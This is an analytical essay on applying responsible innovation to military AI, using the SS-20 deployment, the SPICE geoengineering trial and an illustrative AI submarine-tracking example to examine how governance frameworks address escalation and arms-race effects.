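# Responsible Innovation in Military AI: Anticipating the Strategic Effects of New Weapons

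## Responsible innovation and the strategic effects of weapons

Responsible innovation is an approach to governing research and technology in which innovators try to anticipate the effects of their work, examine their own assumptions, include other people in the discussion and change course in response. It developed around 2010, largely among funders of civilian science. Applying it to military artificial intelligence (AI) means also anticipating how foreign governments will react, because a new weapon can change how rivals arm, behave in a crisis and weigh striking first, even if nobody fires it. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design*, the 2025 report of an international commission on military AI, also describes stakes that extend beyond the battlefield to international peace and security.

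The Soviet SS-20 missile had an effect of this kind. In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union began replacing the older nuclear missiles it aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, which had greater range, accuracy and mobility and carried several warheads. In a December 1979 communiqué, NATO cited the SS-20, announced that it would deploy 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe, and offered to negotiate limits (NATO, 1979). The Pershing IIs began to arrive in late 1983. The SS-20 was never used in war, and its main consequence for the Soviet Union was a new American missile within range of its territory.

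In *Gorbachev's View of the SS–20s*, an extract from his memoirs, Gorbachev (1995) concluded that his predecessors had deployed the SS-20 missile "without the necessary political and strategic analysis of its possible consequences". The West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt had warned a Soviet official that deployment would force the West into serious counter-measures. Soviet military experts knew that they had no defence against the Pershing II, and according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, later chief of the general staff, advised against the SS-20. Accounts differ on who overrode such doubts. Gorbachev writes that the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, proposed the missile to Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, cite a Central Committee official who said that three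 defence and arms-industry chiefs made the decision without expert input, under pressure from the design bureaus and factories.

Gorbachev is not a neutral witness, since a blunder by his predecessors helped him defend, against critics at home, the 1987 treaty that abolished these missiles. Savranskaya and Blanton also point out that Western governments were already discussing new nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union made its choice, so some of the response might have come anyway. The threat from the Pershing II is also disputed. Gorbachev wrote that the missile would reach its target within five minutes and described it as a pistol to the head, while Time's *Meting Moscow's Threat*, published just before the NATO decision, gave it a range of about 1,000 miles, enough to reach the western Soviet Union but probably not Moscow. American specialists later said much the same, but the Soviet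 leadership did not believe them. That disbelief matters here as much as the true range, because the Soviet Union reacted to the weapon it thought it faced.

A weapon's first-order effects are the damage it does to its targets and the military tasks it lets its owner carry out. Its second-order strategic effects are the changes in other states' behaviour, forces or fears that follow from its existence or use.

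### The four dimensions

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) wrote the standard account of responsible innovation, *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, for the UK research councils, the public bodies that fund British science. Their framework has four dimensions.

- Anticipation: innovators describe and consider the possible impacts of their work, both those they intend and those they do not.
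- Reflexivity: they examine the commitments and assumptions built into the work. Ustinov's ministry could present the SS-20 as a replacement for obsolete equipment, and a reflexive ministry would have asked whether anyone in Bonn or Washington would see it that way.
- Inclusion: they deliberate with stakeholders, users and the wider public, who may notice what specialists miss.
- Responsiveness: they answer questions from outside and adjust the project. An organisation can do everything else on this list and still build exactly what it first planned, so much of the framework's practical value rests here.

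Stilgoe and colleagues distinguish anticipation from prediction. Anticipation means asking "what if?" about a range of plausible outcomes and preparing for them. They consider the way science and society shape each other too complex and uncertain to predict a single future. A confident forecast can also make one future look settled when people could still avoid it. A Soviet planner in 1975 could have anticipated NATO's response without foreseeing 108 launchers, by listing a matching deployment as plausible and asking what the Soviet Union would do about it.

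A list of plausible outcomes is, however, hard to score afterwards, and a minister deciding whether to forgo a weapon because of a possible harm will want to know how likely that harm is.

### The SPICE trial

The framework developed partly through the Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project, which three UK research councils funded from 2010 to 2013. SPICE studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Most of the work was modelling and laboratory research, but the team also planned a field trial in which a hose held up by a tethered balloon would spray water from a height of one kilometre. The team would use the results in computer models of a full-scale system at 20 kilometres.

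The trial had passed ethical review and its physical risk was negligible. The funder nevertheless placed a decision gate in front of it, meaning a point at which a project may continue only if it has met stated conditions. Macnaghten (2023), in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body*, describes the panel that judged the project at the gate: an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a member from civil society and two social scientists. They applied five criteria:

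1. The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the principal risks.
2. The test complies with the relevant regulations.
3. The team has a clear account of the project's nature and purpose for outsiders.
4. The team has described future applications and their impacts, and has set up a way to review them as information emerges.
5. The team has identified ways to learn what the public and stakeholders think of those applications.

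The panel passed the project on safety and compliance, which an ordinary risk assessment would have covered anyway. It gave only a provisional pass on the other three criteria, pending further work on what the balloon was for.

The trial never took place, though nobody formally rejected it. According to Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*, the team gave up after a long wait for the main funder's approval. Before the project began, two Cambridge engineers, one of them a member of the SPICE team, and a consultant had also filed a patent on the delivery apparatus. Nobody accused them of wrongdoing, but some colleagues feared that opponents would see a financial motive. The gate did affect the outcome, but partly through delay and partly alongside these concerns about the patent, since none of its five criteria mentioned financial interests.

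Macnaghten concludes that timing is critical and that the governance of research is hard to separate from questions about eventual deployment. The public discussion groups he reports from December 2012 support this. One participant worried that if only the superpowers had such a technology, they could hold everyone else to ransom. The participant had identified a second-order strategic effect of a technology that its developers had designed to cool the climate.

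A later American case ended in a similar way. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues wrote *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (2024) as members of an independent committee that Harvard University convened in 2019 to advise on a proposed stratospheric experiment. Harvard cancelled the experiment in March 2024. Neither project reached its outdoor test, so the two cases provide little evidence of how this kind of oversight performs when work goes ahead, and a defence ministry might reasonably suspect that it mainly causes delay.

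### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge made a more general version of Macnaghten's point about timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He observed that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects, and that by the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive. This problem is known as the dilemma of control. The SPICE panel faced it at the early stage, when the hose was easy to stop but the planetary system the panel was judging existed only on paper.

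The SS-20 fits the second half of the dilemma better than the first. Some of the necessary knowledge was available early, from Schmidt and from Soviet officers, but it did not reach or persuade the people who decided. By the time NATO's response made the decision's drawbacks clear, the Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of missiles and had an industry with a stake in them. Reversing the decision required a treaty with the United States. By June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles under the treaty, according to Lifflander (2012) in *Q&A*.

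Collingridge advised choosing technologies that remain cheap and quick to correct, because he expected some forecasts to be wrong and did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that the literature on responsible innovation often cites the dilemma but does not engage with it in matching depth. For weapons, his neglected advice is probably the more useful part, because it applies even where anticipation fails.

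### Escalation, stability and the security dilemma

Escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, is one of the second-order effects that strategists study. It is deliberate when a government chooses to intensify or widen the conflict, inadvertent when a government takes a step that it considers limited but its opponent does not, and accidental when it results from a malfunction or mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistook sunlight on high clouds for five American missiles. A Soviet launch in response would have been accidental escalation.

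Crisis stability means that no state in a crisis has a strong incentive to strike first. Missiles that arrive within minutes weaken it, because a government that fears losing its forces or its leaders has reason to fire on an uncertain warning. Gorbachev told Lifflander that the Pershing II had raised the risk of nuclear war in this way, including the risk that a technical fault would start one.

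The usual remedy is a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A missile submarine provides one if the enemy cannot find it at sea. If both sides have such forces, neither gains much by striking first.

Arms-race stability means that no state has a strong incentive to build up its forces in response to a rival's. Missile defence is the classic threat to this stability. In 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe argued that defences against nuclear missiles would protect neither superpower and would lead both to build more missiles. Altmann (2026) writes in *Military technology assessment and preventive arms control* that such arguments contributed to the 1972 treaty that strictly limited these defences.

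A missile defence can look like a threat because it weakens an opponent's ability to retaliate. Suppose state B has 100 missiles and a surprise attack by state A would destroy 90 of them, leaving ten for retaliation. If A builds a defence that stops 80 percent of incoming missiles, only two of the ten will arrive. (Altmann reports that independent experts credit Israel with stopping 80 to 85 percent of Iran's conventionally armed missiles in 2024.) If A can still destroy nine in ten on the ground, B needs 500 missiles for 50 to survive and ten to get through. A's defence therefore gives B a reason to expand its arsenal fivefold.

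This is an example of the security dilemma, John Herz's 1950 term for a situation in which one state's measures to defend itself make other states less secure, so they arm in turn. Altmann sees it again in the US president's 2025 plan to defend the whole country against all kinds of missiles. In the order announcing the plan, the president also promises to keep America's second-strike capability secure, and Altmann expects Russia and China to do all they can to keep theirs.

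Strategic stability means both crisis stability and arms-race stability, and strengthening one can weaken the other. For example, a state that doubles its submarine fleet may make a first strike against it pointless but also alarm a rival into building more.

### From civilian to military technology

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs ran a joint initiative that used responsible innovation to address the dangers civilian AI could pose to international peace. Altmann's comparison of civilian and military technology explains why responsible innovation is harder to apply to weapons.

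Civilian regulators try to prevent injury and damage, which come mostly from accidents and sometimes from misuse, but weapons designers intend such harm. The first SPICE criterion, that the test be safe, therefore has no direct equivalent for a warhead in use. Altmann instead asks whether a new weapon would make war more likely or more terrible, and how states might prevent that. Armed forces already assess new weapons, but to increase their own fighting strength. He sees no strict line between the two kinds of study, because the technical analysis is often the same and people who rely on nuclear deterrence also want to avoid destabilising it. A defence ministry may therefore find Altmann's kind of assessment more useful than its humanitarian origins suggest.

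Secrecy obstructs inclusion. The SPICE panel could invite a civil society member and publish its concerns, whereas a weapons programme often cannot describe its product to the public, let alone to the rival whose reaction is at issue. It is less clear how much of this secrecy is necessary. In the SS-20 case, it seems to have shut out the Soviet Union's own experts, which did not keep anything from NATO. NATO published the numbers and types of its missiles four years before they arrived. The 1987 treaty went much further, giving the exact locations of missile sites in a 126-page appendix and providing for continuous monitoring at missile factories. During the Cold War, some scientists who advised governments under secrecy rules also found ways to warn the public, as Garwin and Bethe did in *Scientific American*.

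The SPICE gate worked because the funder controlled the money and could make the team wait. A defence ministry can hold its own projects to conditions in the same way, but no authority can do this for all countries, so international limits depend on states' consent. States have sometimes agreed to limits before a weapon entered service, as with blinding lasers in 1995. They can also withdraw, as the United States did from the missile-defence treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Altmann, who favours such agreements, concedes that they did not significantly slow the competition in weapons technology.

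Restraint may also benefit a rival. A state that abandons a weapon may later face it in a rival's hands, whereas a university that abandons an experiment loses only some knowledge. NATO's ministers reasoned this way in 1979, when they wrote that the Soviet Union had improved its long-range forces while NATO's own in Europe had stood still, and that a commitment to deploy was necessary both for deterrence and for serious negotiations. The argument is persuasive when the rival will build regardless, but weaker when the rival builds in response. By Gorbachev's account, the Soviet Union would have been safer without the SS-20 even if NATO had promised nothing in return. How far that is true depends on what NATO would have deployed anyway.

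## Who must assess strategic effects, and at what stage

By one account, three defence and arms-industry chiefs chose the SS-20 without consulting anyone who might have objected. More people have some say over a military AI system: the researchers whose methods it uses, their funders, the company that builds it, the defence ministry that buys it, the legislature that pays for it and the international bodies that debate limits. Nearly all of them work under some framework for assessing AI, but most of these frameworks concern legality, safety or reliability, and few require anyone to consider how a rival will respond.

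### Researchers and funders

SIPRI has tried hardest to give researchers this task. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research and Innovation for International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Brockmann and Richards, 2020) proposed responsible innovation as an "upstream" approach to arms control, for practical reasons. Diplomats had discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, and governments often lacked the technical staff to keep up with the field. Researchers understand the technology and work on it before there is a weapon for a treaty to limit.

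The proposal explicitly covers strategic effects. Boulanin and his co-authors want researchers and engineers to consider the second- and third-order consequences of their work, using impact assessments, foresight exercises, fail-safe designs and caution in publishing results. They would connect this work to the compliance programmes that universities and companies already run for export controls. That seems sensible, because export controls, unlike most statements of AI ethics, have legal force.

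Responsible innovation has no enforcement mechanism and no common method. Researchers can often flag a possible strategic effect of their work, but they seldom know enough to estimate it. Someone who improves image recognition can see that an army might use it, but not whether it will end up in a border camera or a missile, and a rival would react very differently to the two.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should help write the rules for finished weapons as well. It proposes extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning that poses risks such as unpredictable escalation, and that contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without human oversight. This would cover software that advises commanders, which definitions based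 on "full autonomy" leave out.

They also point out that an arms race can begin before a weapon works. Governments that are unsure what AI weapons will do may overestimate them to avoid investing too little, and rivals then invest in response. An arms race depends on what rivals believe about a system, so the two criteria, which are based on how the system behaves, deal poorly with this danger.

Funders have more power than researchers, as the SPICE gate showed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, contains the current instructions for American defence research. Agencies must prioritise research on AI reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. The memorandum defines reliability, for example, as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. All four qualities describe how well a system serves its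 owner. A funder could therefore follow the instruction fully without paying for a study of how a rival would react, though the instruction does not forbid such a study.

### Companies

SIPRI's later study, *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), came out of the institute's joint initiative with the United Nations and drew on more than 200 experts. It distinguishes between misuse, accidents and structural risks. Structural risks are the closest to second-order strategic effects because they can arise when nobody misuses the technology and nothing malfunctions. For example, a company that releases a highly capable model for anyone to download may change how countries compete in military technology.

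The study found that companies with the most advanced models routinely take measures against misuse, but their efforts are inconsistent and some disclose much less than others about how they assess risk. Smaller firms commonly reported that military uses of civilian products were rarely a top priority. The study concludes that self-governance will not be enough and that governments must set minimum standards, because risk management is a collective action problem in which careful companies bear costs that careless competitors avoid. This is a firmer position than SIPRI's in 2020, when part of the appeal of responsible innovation was that it did not necessarily need hard regulation.

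Athena AI, made by a company of the same name in Brisbane, Australia, shows how a defence company can apply the four dimensions. It is an AI decision-support system, which means that it analyses information or proposes actions and a human makes the decision. It looks for non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of surrender or injury, and warns the operator not to target the people or objects concerned.

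In the project described in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), a former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions made with limited intelligence, and outside experts reviewed them. Philosophers, lawyers and specialists in human factors then held workshops with the project team, which led to a 70-page legal and ethical framework that the team reviews every six months. At every project milestone, the team also goes through a matrix of ethical risks that lists the action each risk requires, who is responsible and when they must act.

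The paper maps this work onto the framework of Stilgoe and colleagues, counting the scenarios as anticipation, the workshops as reflexivity, and user-centred design as inclusion. It treats following legal and ethical frameworks, answering to users and stakeholders, and maintaining the risk matrix as responsiveness.

The project examined humanitarian law, biased data, mislabelled objects and how far operators should trust the software. In the published account, nobody asks whether an army that clears targets faster would leave its opponent less time to back down, or how a neighbouring state would see the system. Inclusion was also narrower than in SPICE, which consulted the public about the technology's purpose. Omitting the strategic questions may not matter much for this product, since software that tells soldiers whom not to shoot is unlikely to frighten another government. But the same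 procedure would also omit them for a long-range missile.

The account is also a self-assessment, since its authors include a member of the company and staff of the defence research centre that worked with it. Much of the testing was still to come when they wrote it. They acknowledge that this kind of work takes firms time and money, and they think wider adoption will require mandates, for instance in the rules for buying and testing systems.

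A company has the most influence before it signs a contract. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic wanted contractual assurances that the US military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the technology in any way it considered lawful and tried to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The June memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has an obvious reason for this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon during a war, but it means that a company with strategic objections has to raise them early.

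### Defence ministries

The main binding duty on states is the legal weapons review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Article 36 covers the earliest stages, but Roberson and colleagues observe that reviews typically come late in the purchasing process, when the design is hard to change.

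A reviewer should identify a missile that an arms control treaty bans, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions covers every rule of international law that applies to the state. But no general rule forbids a state from acquiring weapons that alarm its neighbours. For example, no treaty banned the SS-20 missile when the Soviet Union deployed it.

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main American rule on autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued it to replace a 2012 version. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that its core had not changed. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use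 force, and must reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding (giving it to forces for operational use).

These approvals are decision gates that give powerful officials two opportunities to ask how a rival might react. The directive mostly requires them to check legality, testing, safety and human judgment. It comes closest to strategic effects in its aim of preventing unintended engagements, in which a weapon attacks something its commander did not intend. Outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers go further. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

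The June memorandum ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and reviewed annually after that. It requires AI systems to respect the chain of command and agencies to test them rigorously. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order of the same week as a turn towards caution. This reading is only partly persuasive, because the memorandum's first policy aim is faster adoption and it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". The department's January 2026 AI strategy had gone further, rating the risk of moving too slowly above that of imperfect alignment.

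The same preference for speed appears in an October 2026 memorandum on weapons that shoot down drones. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, explain any refusal in writing and generally complete legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Drone defences at American bases probably alarm nobody, so moving quickly may do no strategic harm. Applying the same rules to other weapons would be more worrying, because warnings about a rival's future behaviour rarely come with proof, and officials who must justify every refusal will find it hard to act on them.

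American planning treats rivals mainly as a reason to move faster. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026. The doctrine suggests that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances in AI may require completely autonomous systems, though a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. A Chinese or Russian planner could make the same argument about the United States. This is the security dilemma again, so a strategic assessment would have to treat a rival's behaviour as partly a result of America's choices.

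The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), makes senior officers accountable for applying five principles throughout a system's life: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Human-centricity covers a system's effects on people, which could in theory include the effects of a war the system made more likely. But none of the principles requires project teams to study how other states might react.

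The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, sets out similar expectations internationally. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. It calls for legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing throughout a system's life and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which was the clause most directly concerned with strategic stability. The version that states endorsed in November 2023 omitted that clause.

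### Why a lawful and reliable weapon can be destabilising

Suppose a navy builds AI software that finds submarines in data from undersea sensors. The software has no warhead and leaves every decision to a human. Lawyers would probably have few objections, and testers would approve it if it found submarines.

Suppose that a rival relies on four submarines at sea for its second-strike capability, and that the navy can destroy any submarine it finds. If the software has a 20 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.2⁴, or about 99.8 percent. If engineers raise the detection rate to 90 percent, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. The improvement destabilises the relationship because it gives the rival a reason to build more submarines or, in a crisis, to fire before it loses them.

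Legal reviewers check whether a use of force would break a rule, and testers check whether a system meets its specification. Neither check covers what a rival fears. A weapon can be unlawful and still have little effect on strategic stability. States banned blinding lasers because of the injuries they cause, but these weapons would have given states little reason to strike first.

Reliability rules help prevent accidental escalation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an AI border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, a failure that good testing might catch. Testing helps much less with inadvertent escalation and arms racing, because these can occur when a system does exactly what its owner wants.

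### Legislatures

A legislature can demand a strategic assessment as a condition of funding. The US Congress did so for major weapons in a 1975 law on arms control impact statements. It now has several opportunities to do the same for autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth started Project Agincourt, which is meant to produce an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command without new legislation, but must notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may require a law.

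So far Congress has pushed for faster adoption. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise a similar command with its own budget line and authority over operational testing. Legislators also depend on the ministry for most of what they know about a weapon, so a requirement to assess strategic effects would probably need to give them access to the results.

### International bodies

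International bodies discuss strategic effects more than most defence ministries do in public, but they have the least control over any particular project. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are one forum for these discussions. According to GC REAIM, 58 states endorsed the Call to Action from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, and 63 endorsed the Blueprint for Action from Seoul in 2024. Support was weaker at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, where 35 of the 85 attending countries signed the declaration and the United States and China did not. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027.

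The Dutch foreign ministry set up GC REAIM at the first summit, but the commission's conclusions are independent and non-binding. Its central idea is "responsibility by design", which means building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development. It recommends that states assess risks and identify points for intervention from a system's conception to its retirement. A ministry could add strategic effects to those assessments. Only one of the commission's five core recommendations directly addresses a danger to strategic stability. It calls for a legally binding agreement that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

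The UN General Assembly voted on similar issues in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. A resolution on military AI and international peace passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, and set up informal exchanges in Geneva. Another, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Most nuclear-armed states voted against it, including the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. In the October 2026 debate, the United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

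The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. The latest round ended on 21 November 2026. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

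The convention exists to restrict weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and the main proposals follow that purpose. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. A ban on unpredictable weapons would also remove some causes of accidental escalation, but it would not affect the submarine-finding software.

The table compares these instruments as of early December 2026.

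| Instrument | Who acts | When | Must they examine escalation or arms racing? | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPRI proposals, 2020 and 2025 | Researchers and companies, with state support | Throughout research and development | Recommended, not required | Voluntary changes |
| Athena AI method | Company, with outside experts | During design and at each milestone | No | The team redesigns, mitigates or monitors |
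| Article 36 review | States party to the protocol | From study to adoption, but usually late | No, unless a treaty limits the weapon | The state may not use the weapon where the law forbids it |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senior defence officials | Before development and before fielding | Only through unintended engagements | Officials can withhold approval |
| UK JSP 936 | Ministry of Defence | Throughout a system's life | Not among its five principles | Mitigation, or referral to more senior officials |
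| Political Declaration | Endorsing states | Throughout a system's life | No | States should correct or deactivate the system, but this is not binding |
| GC REAIM report | States, armed forces and industry | From conception to retirement | Only nuclear decisions among its core recommendations | Nothing binding |
| UN resolutions | Member states | In annual debates | States discuss both, but assess no particular weapon | Nothing binding |
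| Geneva talks | Parties to the convention | Over the next two years | Not in the main proposals | Depends on the instrument |

### When to assess

Collingridge's dilemma implies that as a project advances, assessors learn more about its effects but have less power to change it. This is only roughly true of strategic effects, because a rival may react to an announcement years before the weapon arrives.

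At the concept stage, the submarine-finding software is very easy to drop or redirect. Assessors would have to guess how well it will work, but they don't need test data to work out which of a rival's forces it would threaten if it worked perfectly. If a ministry could do only one assessment, this would probably be the best time for it.

During development, engineers can still limit where a system operates or which steps require human approval, but a growing number of contractors and officials want the project to continue. Testing then provides the first good evidence of performance. For the submarine finder, it would show whether the detection rate is closer to 20 or 90 percent, a difference that would change the strategic conclusion. A rival that observes the test may learn some of the same information.

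At the purchase stage, the ministry and the legislature control the money and know how many units they are considering. The number matters because a few sensors around a harbour are much less threatening than a network across an ocean. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that, according to the two officials leading Project Agincourt, "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. A weapon could do very well by this standard and still make a rival more likely to strike first.

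Once a system is fielded, assessors can see what rivals do. The government that owns it can still change its location, numbers and use, but withdrawing it is expensive, and the government may want a concession from its rival in return, as the Soviet Union did with its SS-20 missiles.

A software update restores some leverage, because engineers can remove a capability from a whole fleet without rebuilding it. They can add one just as easily, so there is reason to repeat the assessment after significant changes. Current American rules deal with the quality of the code. Guidance that took effect in September 2026 requires a human to approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A rival usually cannot see an update, however, so it has little reason to believe that a limit set only in software exists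 or will still be there in a crisis.

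## Working out the strategic effects of a proposed system

An assessor at the concept stage has no test data and cannot ask the rival what it will do, so it helps to work in a fixed order. Altmann, a physicist who studies arms control, divides the task into four steps:

1. Technical analysis. Assessors work out from science and engineering what properties the system would have, how its effects would spread and what they would do to a target.
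2. Military use. They ask how armed forces would probably use it, against which targets, in what unusual ways and with what collateral damage.
3. Consequences. They check the results against a list of criteria.
4. Limits. If the system does badly on even one criterion, they devise possible limits, look for ways to verify them and decide how far the limits must cover civilian uses.

Altmann (2017), in *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control*, lists nine criteria in three groups:

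- Arms control and law: the system should not endanger existing or planned treaties, should respect humanitarian law and should be of no use for weapons of mass destruction.
- Stability: it should not destabilise the military situation, cause an arms race or spread military technology, materials or knowledge.
- People, environment and society: it should not endanger people, the environment or sustainable development, social and political systems, or the infrastructure that a society depends on.

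A system can do badly in more than one group. Altmann (2020) warns in *Technology, Arms Control and World Order* that a large build-up of anti-satellite weapons could make states fear a first strike, and that debris from tests already endangers other satellites.

The criteria are not weighted, and almost any effective weapon gives somebody a reason to respond, so a strict assessor would send most weapons on to the last step. The list is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ranking them. Altmann does, however, put avoiding war ahead of limiting damage or saving money when the goals of arms control conflict.

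The steps are easier to follow with the earlier example of a navy whose AI software tracks a rival's four missile submarines.

### Technical analysis: can the navy find the boats?

As before, the numbers are illustrative, and the navy can destroy any boat it locates. If the tracker has a 0.5 probability of locating each boat at a given moment, independently of the others, the chance of locating all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. At 0.9, it is about 66 percent.

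But the results may not be independent. The boats may share a hull design, a home port or a radio link, and a method that exploits a shared weakness may find all of them or none. In that case, the chance of finding all four is the same as the chance of finding a given boat.

| Probability of locating each boat | All four found, if independent | All four found, if all or none | None found, if independent | None found, if all or none |
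|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 90% | 0.01% | 10% |

At 0.5, the tracker finds two boats on average in both cases. A test report with only the average would hide an eightfold difference in the chance of disarming the rival.

Correlation also raises the chance that the navy finds no boats and faces retaliation from all four. That might deter a navy that had to strike without knowing what it had found, but not one that knew when it had located every boat, because it could wait for such a day. If each day brought an independent 6 percent chance of locating all four, the navy would have about an 86 percent chance of at least one such day in a month. This estimate is too pessimistic, because results on successive days would be related and false alarms would leave the navy unsure what it had found. Even so, a probability for a single day can make the danger look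 much smaller than it is.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) calculates what a real hunt might achieve. In its example, ten American attack submarines look for five Russian or Chinese missile boats in 3 million square kilometres of sea. Two submarines search each missile boat's patrol area of 600,000 square kilometres, moving at 10 kilometres an hour and detecting anything within 10 kilometres on either side. Together they sweep 400 square kilometres an hour, so they take about 63 days to cover the area once.

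Because a moving boat can enter water that the hunters have already searched, the chance of finding it within *t* days is roughly 1 − e^(−*t*/63), which is a little over 60 percent for 60 days and about 95 percent for 180. Stefanick treats the five searches as independent, so the chance of finding all five boats is about 10 percent within 60 days and 77 percent within 180.

Most of his assumptions favour the hunters, who know the patrol areas, have no false alarms and meet no resistance. Even so, tracking all five boats at the same time, which a surprise disarming strike would require, is much harder than finding each boat once in six months. In a long conventional war, the hunters could instead sink boats as they found them, and the rival would see its second-strike capability shrink month by month.

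AI could make missile submarines easier to find, but Stefanick expects it to help the side protecting them at least as much. Neural networks can classify sounds better than older methods when they have enough data, and a navy can collect far more data in its own waters than in a distant rival's. The networks still perform worse when a submarine's sound is weak compared with the background noise. The defender can also search for the attack submarines that are looking for its missile submarines. If its seabed sensors are three times as likely to detect an attack submarine in a given period as that submarine is to detect the missile submarine, the defender has a 75 percent chance of making the first detection.

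Large numbers of underwater drones would not easily solve the problem either. If each drone had a communication range of 10 kilometres, a navy would need about 100,000 of them on station to hand over the trail from one to the next across 10 million square kilometres of open ocean.

In the most recent detailed study, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) similarly concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to materialise in the coming decades. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, offers a real, though incremental, improvement.

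Others expect much faster change. An article from City St George's, University of London, suggested in September 2025 that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. Asia Times describes possibly state-approved Chinese articles that credit an AI system with cutting enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5 percent, though it also reports significant caveats. In testimony to a US commission on China, Horowitz (2026) judged that China's Transparent Oceans programme and underwater drones show the ambition to challenge American undersea power but not yet the capacity. He called his conclusions tentative because little information is public.

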